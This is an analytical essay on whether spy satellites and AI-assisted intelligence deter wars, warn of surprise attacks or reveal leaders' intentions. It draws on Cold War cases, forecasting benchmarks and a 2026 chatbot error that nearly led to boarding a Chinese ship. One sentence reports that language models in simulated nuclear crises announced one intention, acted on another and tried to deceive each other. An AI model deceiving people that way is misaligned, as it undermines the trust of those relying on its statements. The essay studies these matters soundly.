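One rivalry cannot show whether satellites prevent wars in general. *Spying from Space* (Early and Gartzke, 2021) studies pairs of states from 1950 to 2010, comparing new data on which countries had reconnaissance satellites with records of militarized interstate disputes. In these disputes, one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. The study counts only those with high casualties.

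Serious disputes were significantly less likely when either the potential attacker or its target had spy satellites, and the effect was especially strong when both did. "Significantly" here means only that chance is an unlikely explanation, and the effect could still be small. In an article for the Lowy Institute, Early and Gartzke report that the result for potential targets holds after allowing for national power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries.

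Their explanation is that spy satellites still work when the target knows about them, unlike most other methods of spying. A government that discovers an intruder in its computers will shut the intruder out, but one that knows a satellite is overhead can do little about it short of an attack that might start a war. A state planning an invasion therefore knows that its rival will probably see the preparations. The invader loses the advantage of surprise, and the rival has less reason to strike first out of fear.

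Early and Gartzke also explain why satellites need not make attackers bolder. A state that secretly discovers a rival's weakness is tempted to attack, as in Lindsey's model. But when everyone can see a state's advantage and the weaker side cannot quickly remove it, the weaker side should make concessions instead. If this explanation is right, some of the peace comes from those concessions, which are less bloody than war but not necessarily fairer.

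The argument's weak point is that a country can know it is being photographed without knowing what the pictures reveal. The United States kept Corona's photographs classified until 1995, so Soviet commanders could be sure that satellites were passing overhead, but not which Soviet weaknesses American planners had noticed. Open spying exposes a large troop movement much more reliably than it exposes what an attacker secretly knows.

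The statistics also rest on fewer independent cases than there are pairs of states. China launched its first spy satellite in 1975, according to Literary Hub's *Is Space the Final Frontier of Espionage?*, and for about a decade it, the United States and the Soviet Union were the only clear owners. In a world of 150 states, 444 pairs include at least one of these three countries, but only three pairs have satellites on both sides. Anything else that kept the three from fighting one another would look like an effect of satellites.

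Nuclear weapons are the obvious candidate, because all three countries had them before they had spy satellites. A statistical control can separate their effects only if enough states have one and not the other, and for much of the period few did. The bias could run the other way, though. Bailo and Goldsmith, in *No paradox here?*, discuss the theory, supported by some recent research, that nuclear weapons prevent nuclear war but encourage conventional fighting. If the theory is right, nuclear weapons would partly hide any calming effect of satellites.

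Wealth raises a similar problem. As countries grow richer, battle deaths tend to fall for them and their opponents, and rich countries are more likely to buy satellites. Controlling for national power does not fully solve this, because the usual index measures population, industry and armed forces, so a large poor country can score higher than a small rich one.

Satellites might also be as much a result of peace as a cause of it, since a government at war for its survival has little money for space. But states in long rivalries have the most reason to want satellites, which would make owners look more warlike than other states and lead the study to understate any benefit. Following the same pairs of states before and after one of them acquired satellites would help separate these effects, but satellites mostly spread late. Wilson (2021) cites a US Air Force report that 38 countries had reconnaissance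 or remote-sensing satellites by 2018, and that the number of non-American satellites had tripled in a decade.

The list of disputes is itself flawed because it mixes clashes between armed forces with cases in which a government protested another state's treatment of private citizens. Gibler and Little, in *Heterogeneity in the Militarized Interstate Disputes (MIDs), 1816-2001*, find that this mixing biases most analyses, and that keeping only fatal disputes does not remove the bias. Early and Gartzke's higher threshold probably removes many of the protest cases but leaves fewer events to study.

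Owning satellites did not keep states out of large wars. The United States had them when it fought in Vietnam, and China had them when it invaded Vietnam in 1979. *When the Enemy Has Our Eyes* describes how, in the 1991 Gulf War, France stopped selling imagery to Iraq and the Soviet Union turned against Iraq, leaving the United States with a temporary monopoly. The United States used its satellites to help win the war.

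Russia's attack on Ukraine was an early test of the claim outside the data. In January 2022, Early and Gartzke wrote in Good Authority that Russia could no longer invade by surprise, and that the size of the force it would need instead "could give Putin pause". Putin invaded the next month, and they later wrote in 360info that "even a generally effective deterrent fails some of the time". One war cannot refute a claim about averages, but this one shows a limit of satellite surveillance as a deterrent. Surveillance takes away only the benefit of surprise, so it does little to stop a leader who expects to win without surprise.

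Early and Gartzke plausibly explain why large surprise invasions became harder, and they find a correlation that fits their explanation. But the correlation is too hard to separate from the effects of nuclear weapons and wealth to show how many wars satellites prevented, if any.

### What AI-enabled sensing inherits

Spy satellites eased tensions between the superpowers during the Cold War, but under fairly unusual conditions. Both sides had them, each knew the other was watching, and neither could easily hide the weapons the other most wanted to count.

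Governments without satellites can now buy pictures from commercial operators, so the first condition has spread well beyond the superpowers. The ability to analyse those pictures has spread less evenly. A country with the Maven system can search thousands of images for a pattern that a poorer neighbour, looking at the same images, will miss. Surveillance may therefore be one-sided even when both countries have the same pictures, which is closer to the situation between the United States and Iraq in 1991 than between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1972.

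Only some of the openness of spy satellites carries over to AI-enabled intelligence. Astronomers and rival militaries can track a satellite, but nobody outside an agency can observe what the agency's software infers from the images. A state cannot be deterred by a detection ability it doesn't know about. But if its rival announces the ability, the state may learn how to defeat it, so the rival has a reason to keep it secret.

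Hiding weapons from surveillance has become harder in some ways and easier in others. The first Soviet ICBM needed a huge, fixed launch complex, so even Corona's blurred pictures could help rule out a large force. Software that combines frequent images with radar and radio signals can track much smaller, mobile targets, such as trucks and aircraft. But these are also easier to disguise or imitate, and a decoy that fools a detection program once may fool it everywhere. The 1972 agreements banned deliberate concealment from the other side's satellites, but no treaty bans painting trucks so that a rival's software misses them.

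## Can AI warning prevent surprise attacks?

A surprise attack works when the victim fails to notice the preparations, misreads them or responds too late. AI-enabled intelligence is most likely to help states notice preparations. It may help less with interpreting them, and it cannot make a leader act on a warning.

### The case for better warning

An army cannot attack without moving fuel, ammunition, medical supplies and people, and these movements leave traces. Analysts have time to check only some of them. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025), a study for Britain's Alan Turing Institute and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, points out that an analyst may not know that a useful source exists. Software can watch troop positions, radio emissions and local news around the clock. It can also use data from dating apps, which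 can reveal where soldiers have moved.

Because software can compare each day with thousands of earlier ones, it may also notice a change sooner. Conflict Forecast, which two professors built, sorts six million news articles from the past 40 years by topic. It showed a surge in Russian discussion of conflict several months before Russia invaded Crimea in 2014, according to The National (2023). According to Balakrishnan and colleagues, software from the company Rhombus Power reportedly predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and Raven Sentry, an American military system, predicted Taliban attacks in Afghanistan. All three systems are hard to judge without knowing how often they predicted attacks that never came.

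Optimists also expect that a program that can read everything will miss fewer important messages among the routine ones. An attacker that expects to be seen has less to gain from striking first, as Early and Gartzke argued about spy satellites. This holds only if the defender uses the warning to disperse its aircraft, call up reserves or ask allies for help.

### What forecasting systems have done

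In April 2025 Balakrishnan and colleagues concluded that no AI system could reliably predict where and when an international crisis would break out. More precise predictions were possible only over shorter periods. Systems could score political instability years ahead and forecast the outcome of an expected event, such as an election, months ahead, but they could predict where something would happen only days or weeks ahead. Balakrishnan and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts Denmark will be more stable than Niger in two years' time, which most policymakers would say they could predict without a model.

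AI systems have become much better at general forecasting since then. ForecastBench compares them with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from a single round in 2024. But a contest with live human opponents in summer 2026 produced much the same result. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, which could easily be chance. A year earlier, the gap was about 20 points.

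It is less clear how much of this skill would carry over to surprise attacks. On many ForecastBench questions, the systems receive the current price from a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested, human or machine, had clearly beaten that price. An attack that only a few officials know about has no well-informed market, and those officials are trying to mislead anyone who asks. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) treats how well AI systems handle less standard questions as the field's next problem.

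Specialised conflict models do best where people are already fighting. The Economist's *Cloudy, with a chance of revolt* (2026) describes CAST, a model run by ACLED, a non-profit that records political violence around the world. CAST correctly predicted that there would be two battles, four attacks on civilians and no bombings in July 2023 in the Brazilian state of Ceará, where criminal factions had been fighting. ACLED's chief data scientist told the magazine that the best predictor of conflict is past conflict. An official who assesses crises for the UN Development Programme said his team finds three public models, including CAST, useful only once conflict is under way. He said every model appears unreliable at predicting the start of a new conflict.

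VIEWS, another of the three, is a Scandinavian system that forecasts conflict up to three years ahead. It predicted that the deadliest conflicts of 2026 would be in Ukraine, Israel and Palestine, Sudan, Pakistan and Nigeria, according to ReliefWeb's *AI model warns of deadliest conflict zones in 2026*. All five places already had serious violence. Iran, which went to war with the United States and Israel that February, was not on the list. This was not strictly an error, because the list ranked conflicts by expected deaths and did not forecast who would attack whom, but a government worried about a surprise attack would have learned little from it.

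Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, tested two older language models on 660 country-months in 22 countries. The models had to predict whether deaths from conflict would rise more than 30 percent above their recent level. Llama 3.3 predicted a rise in all 210 cases from the countries that English-language news covers least. GPT-4o never predicted one in Israel, Iran, Poland or Belarus, so it missed all five that occurred there, including Israel's in October 2023. A simple statistical formula that used only recent violence did better overall than either model. Newer models would probably do better than these two, which had only a country name and a date to work with. But when Nemkova gave them recent counts of violent events, their overall scores got worse.

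In *Early warning and fundamentals* (2025), ACLED urged the conflict forecasting field to "stop pretending we accurately predict conflict" and to concentrate on monitoring and short-term warning, which ACLED thinks the field does well.

### What an alarm proves

Surprise attacks are so rare that even a very accurate warning system can give mostly false alarms. Suppose a rival attacks in 0.5 percent of months, or about once in 17 years. Suppose also that a warning system catches 95 percent of the attacks and gives a false alarm in 2 percent of months without an attack. About 81 percent of its alarms would then be false.

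Over 10,000 months there would be 50 attacks and 9,950 quiet months. The system would give about 47.5 correct alarms and 199 false ones. When it sounds an alarm, the chance of an attack is therefore 47.5 divided by 246.5, or about 19 percent. If engineers cut false alarms to 0.2 percent of quiet months, there would be only about 20, and the chance would rise to about 70 percent. Catching every attack without reducing false alarms would raise it only from 19 to 20 percent. When attacks are rare, reducing false alarms is usually far more valuable than catching the last few attacks.

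A 19 percent chance of attack is almost 40 times the usual risk, and a government should not ignore it. The right response depends on what each option costs and how much damage it would prevent. Suppose dispersing aircraft costs 1 unit whether or not an attack comes, and prevents 10 units of damage if one does. Dispersal is then worthwhile at any risk above 10 percent. If calling up the reserves costs 5 units and also prevents 10, it is worthwhile only above 50 percent. The 19 percent alarm would justify dispersal but not a call-up, while the 70 percent alarm would justify both.

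The risk of a response depends partly on how the rival reacts to it. *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, suggests asking whether a response is visible to others, whether it can be reversed, whether it creates commitments that are hard to undo, and whether it narrows later options. At a 19 percent chance of attack, a government could reasonably collect more intelligence, consult its allies quietly and put some units on alert inside their bases. Even these steps carry some risk, since the rival may mistake extra surveillance for preparation to attack. At 70 percent, the government could also accept visible steps, including a public warning.

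Neither figure comes close to justifying a pre-emptive attack by a country that could survive a first strike. A government that attacked on every alarm with a 19 percent chance of being right would start an unnecessary war about four times in five, and even with a 70 percent chance it would do so three times in ten.

An alarm is more likely to be correct when there are already other reasons to expect an attack. If a crisis has raised the risk to 10 percent for the month, an alarm from the original system, with its 2 percent false-alarm rate, raises it to about 84 percent. In a normal month, a second alarm from an equally accurate system would raise the chance of an attack from 19 to about 92 percent, but only if the two systems make their mistakes independently. Two programs that examine the same satellite pictures may both misidentify the same decoys, so a report from a human spy could add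 more than a second program.

Any government would also struggle to show that its system's false-alarm rate was as low as those in these examples. To be reasonably confident that the rate was below 0.2 percent, testers would need about 1,500 quiet months without a false alarm, which is 125 years for a single rival. They could pool data from many countries, but only by assuming that all of them prepare for war in similar ways. According to Balakrishnan and colleagues, most conflict datasets contain dozens or hundreds of cases at best, while modellers would like tens of thousands. Nemkova's statistical formula gives some idea of what is realistic. In Israel, Iran, Poland and Belarus, it detected all five rises in violence but also gave about 17 false alarms in 115 quiet months, or about 15 percent.

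### Why warned countries are still surprised

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter gave the classic account of this problem in her 1962 study of Pearl Harbor. American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages, and officials expected war. But the signals that pointed to Hawaii were mixed with noise, by which she meant evidence that was irrelevant or pointed somewhere else, such as the Philippines or Siberia. It is very hard to tell signals from noise before an attack, even though the difference is easy to see afterward.

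Software should help when analysts don't have time to read everything. It helps less when they have read all the evidence and the evidence fits three explanations. More sensors also collect more noise, so a government that adds sensors without improving its analysis could end up worse at warning of attacks.

Richard Betts, an American political scientist, argued that most sudden attacks succeed even though the victim had some warning. Stalin received many reports in 1941 that Germany was about to invade, but he suspected a trick and was afraid of provoking Hitler. *Strategic surprise in the 21st century* (Coyne, Bassi and colleagues, 2026) explains that Betts called intelligence failures "inevitable" because organisations struggle with ambiguity, conflicting evidence and politics. The paper describes the same pattern in the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the October 2023 attack on Israel,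 where agencies had relevant information but did not put it together in time. Software that searched every agency's files at once might well have helped in both cases, if the agencies had allowed the search.

Joel Brenner, a former head of American counterintelligence policy, applies this tradition to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (2026) and in a shorter essay, *Myth of the AI Oracle* (2026). He expects AI to improve short-term political forecasting but not to end strategic surprise.

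Missing data limits what AI warning can do. North Korea remains hard to spy on, however good the software is, and laws and secrecy rules keep some of the data governments do collect out of the systems that could use it. Better models can infer more from incomplete data, and governments can change their own secrecy rules. But if a leader has told only three people about a plan, there may be no data for a model to analyze.

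Brenner also thinks that AI systems trained only on historical data would tend to miss unprecedented events, as CIA analysts did in 1962. American spy planes did not fly over Cuba for 38 days that year because officials disagreed about the danger. Without photographs, the analysts wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had put no offensive missiles there, because it had never done so before. This is probably Brenner's weakest point against current models, because the analysts who made the mistake were human, and AI systems now match expert forecasters on many questions about new, one-off events. A model can also write the case for a surprising move as easily as the case for an ordinary one.

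Deception is harder to deal with. Rivals already plant false information, and Brenner argues that AI makes this worse by producing fakes in huge numbers. A better model may detect more of them, but a rival can use an equally good model to make them. It isn't obvious that the defender would win this contest, since the attacker chooses when to attack and needs to deceive the defender only once.

In other cases leaders had the evidence and dismissed it. In 1973 Israel's head of military intelligence was certain that Egypt would not risk crossing the Suez Canal, despite ample evidence that it intended to. In 1941 senior American officers refused to run a war game about an attack on Pearl Harbor because they thought it too improbable. Brenner says AI cannot solve problems like these. Balakrishnan and colleagues are more hopeful. They think generative AI is less prone to human analysts' biases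 and could suggest scenarios that analysts had not considered.

Each view is partly right. A computer can simulate a thousand improbable attacks with little effort, including those that officers consider a waste of time, so the refusal of 1941 would matter less today. But someone still has to take the results seriously. A United Nations University article argues that accurate conflict forecasts are not enough if governments can't see the reasons behind them. A minister who is sure there will be no war could easily dismiss an unexplained forecast of 19 percent.

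Improbable attacks also appeal to attackers because nobody expects them. In what Brenner calls Handel's paradox, the riskier a plan looks, the less the victim prepares for it, and the less risky it becomes. Good forecasting software may therefore give a rival a reason to choose the attack the software rates least likely.

His deepest objection is that the future is not yet settled. A leader may gather an army without having decided whether to use it, and the decision may depend on what the other side does. Carrying an umbrella does not stop the rain, as Brenner puts it, but governments react to each other. If a defender mobilises and the attacker backs down, the alarm will look false even though it worked. Better models cannot remove this uncertainty, which also makes the records that engineers would use to measure false alarms unreliable.

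Brenner nevertheless accepts that better prediction could add hours or days of warning. Even that much notice can make a surprise attack less rewarding, because aircraft can disperse within hours and many reserve units can assemble within days. The optimists' argument about first strikes therefore survives most of his objections, as long as leaders respond to short notice. His doubts carry much more weight when a defender relies on distant allies, whose help may take weeks to arrive.

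### Exercises as cover for an attack

An attacker that can't hide its preparations can make them look routine. In the spring of 1973 Israel raised its readiness because Egypt seemed about to attack, but no attack came. Egypt kept holding exercises and calling up reservists, then sending them home. When its forces gathered along the Suez Canal before the attack of 6 October, Israeli intelligence took this for another exercise.

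China held at least five large drills around Taiwan between August 2022 and April 2025. One, in May 2024, came shortly after the inauguration of Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te. RSIS notes that other governments could plausibly read it as a political signal, coercion, deterrence or preparation for war. The drills could provide cover for an attack even if China does not intend them to, because each one that ends peacefully gives observers another reason to expect that the next one will too.

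The earlier calculation shows how this makes a warning less reliable. Five drills in 33 months is about a 15 percent chance of a drill each month. Suppose that every drill sets off an alarm, while the system still catches 95 percent of attacks and the risk of an attack stays at 0.5 percent a month. An alarm then means only about a 3 percent chance of attack, instead of 19 percent. That is below the 10 percent at which dispersing aircraft was worthwhile. The defender therefore reasonably stops responding to alarms, which gives the attacker an opportunity for surprise.

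Software can help if it looks for things that exercises usually lack, such as large stocks of blood, civilian ferries taken into military service or hospitals emptied of patients. A rival can fake some of these, but faking all of them several times a year would be expensive, so it helps to watch many indicators at once. However, a system that keeps updating its model of normal activity will come to treat ships surrounding Taiwan as normal after repeated drills, and so repeat Israel's mistake of 1973. Engineers can reduce this risk by also comparing each drill with a fixed description of what an invasion would require.

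A defender can also make its precautions less disruptive. In the example, dispersal caused 1 unit of loss and prevented 10. If regular practice and extra airfields cut the loss from dispersal to 0.2, it would be worthwhile at any risk of attack above 2 percent, and the air force could disperse at every drill without deciding which one was a real attack.

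## Can machines judge intentions as well as they count weapons?

In December 2026 the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said that American intelligence knew exactly what Iran was doing with its nuclear programme. In the same interview, he said he did not trust the word of the leaders of America's main adversaries (Asharq Al-Awsat, *CIA Chief Says Russia Won't End Ukraine War this Winter*, 2026). An agency can often watch a country's weapons programme without that country's help. To learn what the country's leaders intend to do with the weapons, it needs access to people or their messages, and sometimes the leaders have not yet decided.

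### Why intentions are harder to see

Sherman Kent ran the CIA board that wrote America's most important intelligence estimates from 1952 to 1967. In *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964), he separated facts that an agency knows, facts that only the other side knows, and matters that nobody knows. The CIA was certain that the Soviet Union had a heavy bomber called the Bison. Some Soviet official knew how many there were, but the CIA and the US Air Force disagreed about the number. Nobody knew how many bombers of another type the Soviet Union would have in five years, because its leaders might not have decided or might later change their minds.

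Better sensors and software help most with hidden facts, such as how many bombers the other side has, because forces leave physical traces. A spy can steal a secret plan, but leaders may not have decided yet what they will do. Plans also change faster than forces do, since a president can call off an invasion in an afternoon, while an army may need weeks to move a division to a border.

Until a few days before any attack, a division sent to protect a border needs much the same fuel, tents and trucks as one sent to frighten a neighbour or invade it. Even detailed inside knowledge may not reveal the division's purpose. In the 1980s the Soviet and East German intelligence services had agents inside NATO's headquarters and knew how the alliance planned to detect an attack in time to defend itself. They concluded that NATO could use the same arrangements to prepare its own attack.

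### What leaders and agencies look at

The American political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that people tend to fit new evidence to what they already believe about another state. They also have different theories about what the evidence means. An official who thinks governments start wars to distract from trouble at home will treat protests in a rival's capital as a warning, while a colleague who rejects that theory will not.

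Yarhi-Milo (2013), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, studied how governments judge a rival's intentions. She used more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports on British assessments of Nazi Germany and American assessments of the Soviet Union under Carter and in Reagan's second term. Leaders relied heavily on their own theories and on vivid personal impressions, especially from meeting their opponents. Intelligence agencies relied more on the rival's weapons. They spent much of their effort collecting data on weapons and used the resulting expertise to judge intentions. She developed the argument in a book, *Knowing the Adversary* (2014).

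Yarhi-Milo did not ask whether either group judged correctly, so her finding does not show that counting weapons misleads agencies. Counting is the easiest part of intelligence to automate, so AI might give an agency that already relies on weapons inventories more of them. A president who trusts his own impression of a rival may pay no more attention to inventories than before.

### Does more counting lead to the worst case?

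Some people worry that an agency with plenty of data on a rival's capabilities but little on its intentions will assume the worst. Kent understood why this tempts analysts, since nobody can accuse them of complacency if they have warned of everything. But he thought that readers of worst-case estimates would either stop listening or panic and make a badly wrong decision.

If a rival would keep 500 tanks near the border whether it meant to attack or only to defend itself, a more exact count of the tanks should not change anyone's estimate of its intentions. The risk of misjudging those intentions comes from counting the same evidence several times.

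Suppose the chance of an attack is 1 percent, and a system watches for ten signs, such as fuel deliveries, cancelled leave and extra radio traffic. Each sign is twice as likely before an attack as at other times. If all ten appear and the system treats them as independent, it will double the odds ten times and report a 91 percent chance of attack. But suppose all ten always appear together, whenever the rival raises its readiness for any reason. Seeing ten signs is no more informative than seeing one, and the right answer is about 2 percent. A system with this flaw will give higher estimates as its owner adds sensors, even if the rival's plans have not changed. Modellers know how to correct for this overlap, but they need records of which signs appeared together before past attacks, and such records are scarce.

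Analysts sometimes overestimate a threat, as they did during the missile gap. Two years later, American analysts again had plenty of evidence about weapons in Cuba and almost none about intentions, but this time they underestimated the threat.

### The Cuba estimate of September 1962

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union rapidly increased its arms shipments to Cuba. On 19 September the American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate, which concluded that Moscow mainly wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attempt to overthrow it. Most of the weapons the agencies knew about fitted this explanation, because they strengthened Cuba's air and coastal defences.

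The analysts did consider nuclear missiles. The CIA's 1962 estimate, *The Military Buildup in Cuba*, accepted that medium-range missiles there would give the Soviet Union a considerable military advantage. But it judged a submarine base more likely, and described either step as "incompatible with Soviet practice to date". It also said that Soviet leaders "evidently" understood that an offensive base might provoke the United States to intervene. On 14 October an American spy plane photographed the missile sites.

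Kent defended the analysts in his article. He wrote that they had no direct evidence of a Soviet decision, so they relied on the next best evidence, which was that Soviet leaders had acted cautiously in earlier crises. Over six months the agencies had received more than a thousand pieces of information from people in Cuba, and the CIA's inspector general later found eight that could be linked to the missiles. Kent thought that two or three of the eight, at most, should have made analysts stop and think, and none of those had arrived by 19 September.

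Software that read every report at once would therefore probably not have corrected the estimate. It might have picked out the two or three important reports in the weeks that followed. Kent doubted that this would have led the government to act, partly because aerial photographs had repeatedly proved observers on the ground wrong.

The analysts were right that the United States would not accept the missiles, but they wrongly assumed that Khrushchev knew this too. Kent wrote that they "could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". Many years of cautious Soviet behaviour seemed to support the assumption, but could not show what Khrushchev believed about Kennedy in 1962. John McCone, the CIA's director, did suspect that missiles were on the way before there was good evidence of them. Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, a later article in the CIA's journal, draws the lesson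 that "simply being aware of mental traps is not enough".

When analysts lack evidence about intentions, they rely on an assumption, and that assumption determines the direction of their error. The American analysts assumed a careful opponent, while the KGB two decades later assumed an aggressive one.

### RYaN and the number 45

In May 1981 the KGB's chairman, Yuri Andropov, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, told a KGB conference that the United States was "actively preparing for nuclear war". The KGB then began a programme called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", to detect preparations for a surprise strike. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, describes the programme using files from the Stasi, the East German security ministry, which later joined it.

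Fischer, a retired CIA officer, explains that the KGB wanted documents that would reveal an American decision to attack, but had no agents who could get them. It settled for things that people could see and count. By 1986 it had a catalogue of 292 signs, including activity in the White House car park and changes to the storage of blood. Some were based on what the Warsaw Pact itself would do before a war, such as slaughtering cattle in large numbers. Jones, a historian of the episode, thinks the full catalogue is more sensible than its reputation suggests. For example, the watchers had found the aircraft from which an American president would command a nuclear war.

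The KGB required its officers abroad to report alarming signs even when they doubted them. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer secretly working for Britain, called the result a vicious circle, in which headquarters asked for alarming reports, became alarmed when they arrived, and asked for more.

Gordievsky also described a large computer model that gave numbers and weights to military, economic and psychological factors. According to American accounts from the end of the Cold War, it held about 40,000 weighted items and expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power. KGB analysts reportedly considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 percent and dangerously weak below 40, and by 1984 the figure was 45.

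Even if every item in the model had been accurate, the figure of 45 would have measured only strength. To treat it as a warning, the analysts had to assume that the United States might attack once it was far enough ahead. Nothing in the data supported this, and the United States had not attacked in 1961, when it was far ahead in long-range missiles. But the assumption was hidden in the choice of 40 as the danger line. A Soviet leader who received the figure each month would have seen it move with real statistics, as an ordinary measurement would.

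The catalogue had the same weakness. An officer could correctly count the cars outside the White House, but treating the count as a sign of attack depended on an assumption about how Americans would behave before a war.

Historians disagree about how much RYaN mattered. Some believe it helped persuade Soviet leaders in November 1983 that a NATO exercise called Able Archer might be cover for a real attack. Miles rejects this in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), using archives from across the former Soviet bloc. He finds that in 1983 RYaN was still a research project whose staff had not agreed on which signs to include. The Stasi's foreign intelligence chief thought it was a waste of time. A senior Soviet official later pointed out that American warning computers had mistaken geese and forest fires for Soviet attacks. Fischer found no evidence that the KGB or the Stasi ever gave numerical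 weights to the 292 signs, which suggests that the catalogue and the computer model were never properly connected.

Miles found no evidence that Soviet leaders considered striking first during the exercise. RYaN is therefore a better example of how long an assumption can survive once an organisation has built a collection system around it than of a computer nearly starting a war. The Soviet Union closed the programme only in late 1991. The KGB's last chairman said its work had come down to regular reports that one country or another did not intend to drop nuclear bombs in the next few days.

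### Can language models read minds from words?

The KGB counted cars because it lacked the messages it wanted. Optimists can reply that language models make messages far more useful, since they can process more speeches, orders and intercepted conversations than any human staff could. A model could compare everything a leader has said in public over 20 years and identify when the wording changed.

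How much this helps depends on who is speaking and who was meant to hear it. A public threat is weak evidence because, as Fearon argued, the leader may be bluffing. An order to a field hospital or a private call between ministers is usually better evidence, since the speakers are not trying to influence a rival. Evidence of this kind gave the Soviet bloc good reason to stay calm during Able Archer. According to Miles, Soviet officers monitored the channels NATO would use to release nuclear weapons and believed they would recognise a real order, while an East German spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. A language model could have processed such material faster, but somebody would still have had to obtain it.

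Predicting what one person will decide is even harder. In 2025, Balakrishnan and colleagues named this difficulty and poor data as the two main obstacles to using AI to predict political crises. People can act on impulse, and the person who matters may be someone no agency is watching, such as the Tunisian fruit seller who set himself on fire and triggered the Arab Spring.

The CIA has tried to use AI to judge foreign leaders' intentions by building a chatbot that lets analysts question virtual versions of presidents and prime ministers, according to The New York Times' *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025). Kent described an intelligence service that tried something similar with people, setting up a mock Kremlin staff that included former Communists. He wrote that they soon answered Soviet problems with flawless Marxist solutions that Stalin or Khrushchev would have ignored.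 A chatbot trained on a leader's speeches could likewise give answers that follow the leader's doctrine more closely than the leader would.

Human analysts have had some success in understanding foreign leaders. CSIS's *Intelligence Advantage* reviewed declassified CIA work on African leaders from 1961 to 1987 and judged that the agency had understood their attitudes towards dealing with American presidents. A chatbot could reasonably be held to the same standard, although it is easier to work out what a leader wants from a meeting than whether he has secretly decided to invade a neighbouring country.

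*Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) tested part of this skill by asking language models to play individual members and predict their votes. The results fitted earlier research showing that members mostly follow their national party, which makes them much easier to predict than a ruler deciding alone. The models' predictions also leaned towards the centre-left, and the models kept more faithfully to the positions of centre-left members. A similar bias could distort a forecast about a nationalist strongman.

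*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) found that models and human players in simulated international crises explained their diplomatic choices in much the same vocabulary of summits, phone calls and coordination with allies. But the humans were players in a game, so a close match would show that a model can imitate a typical player, not that it can predict Putin or Xi. In the simulated nuclear crises in Payne's *Shall we play a game?* (2026), models could announce one intention and act on another, and they did try to deceive each other. These simulations test how models reason about an opponent's mind, but the opponents were also models. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, argues that even a model that mirrored human decision-making would not capture how weird individual people are.

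A direct test would be to have a model predict what a named leader will decide, then compare its predictions with those of country experts. Forecasting contests include some questions of this sort, and AI systems have done well in these contests, so models plausibly already predict leaders' public decisions about as well as good human forecasters do. This inference doesn't extend to secret decisions, which experts themselves have a poor record of predicting.

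### When a guess becomes a data point

Balakrishnan and colleagues want governments to collect numerical data on leaders' intentions, grievances and biases. They would have analysts compare the outputs of several models as "data points", while engineers keep retraining the models and develop ways to measure data quality. Comparing models is sensible, but their outputs are inferences about a leader's mind, not direct observations like a photograph of a tank.

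Suppose one model reads a president's speeches and rates his hostility at 8 out of 10. Another model combines that rating with satellite counts of his tanks and forecasts a 35 percent chance of attack. A minister who sees only the forecast cannot tell how much of it came from the tank counts and how much from a model's interpretation of the president's tone. The minister's own suspicions may also have shaped the question the models were asked. Yarhi-Milo (2026) warns in *What Happens When AI Is the President’s Advisor?* that AI may return leaders' assumptions to them "with the authority of objective analysis".

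An agency can change an assumption in a numerical model and run it again, which is much harder to do with an assumption in an analyst's head. This gives models an advantage over the written analysis of 1962. If the KGB had rerun its model on the assumption that the United States would use nuclear weapons only if attacked, the figure of 45 percent would have been a disappointing economic statistic. An agency that forecasts a rival's intentions could run every forecast under at least two opposing assumptions about what the rival wants, and give the minister all the results.

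## What happens when officials trust a false machine-made report?

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American commanders received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. They sent up aircraft and prepared to board the ship. The report was wrong. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, that the mistake had come from a chatbot. The mistake was about a ship's cargo, a hidden fact that should be easier for software to establish than a leader's intentions.

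### From a question to a boarding party

An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with intercepted communications and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes that the familiar format apparently made the analysis look like any other intelligence product.

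Just before the boarding, officials examined the report more closely and discovered that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong. They called off the operation and the ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

At least five checks could have caught the error:

| Stage | Possible check | Result |
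|---|---|---|
| The chatbot answers | The analyst compares the answer with the original intelligence | Failed |
| AI drafts the report | Readers see a notice that a chatbot identified the cargo | Apparently missing |
| The report circulates | Someone else confirms the cargo from separate evidence | Failed or did not happen |
| Commanders plan the boarding | Planners ask what the claim rests on | Failed at first |
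| Aircraft are in the air | Officials trace the claim to its source | Worked |

The last row is more reassuring if a routine review led the officials to check the report. A review before every boarding would probably catch the next such error, but one officer's hunch might not. A notice on the report about the machine's role could have prompted the same questions days earlier. The NGA already puts a notice on products that no human has worked on, but this report had a human author who relied on a machine for its central claim. Such reports are likely to be much more common than fully automated ones.

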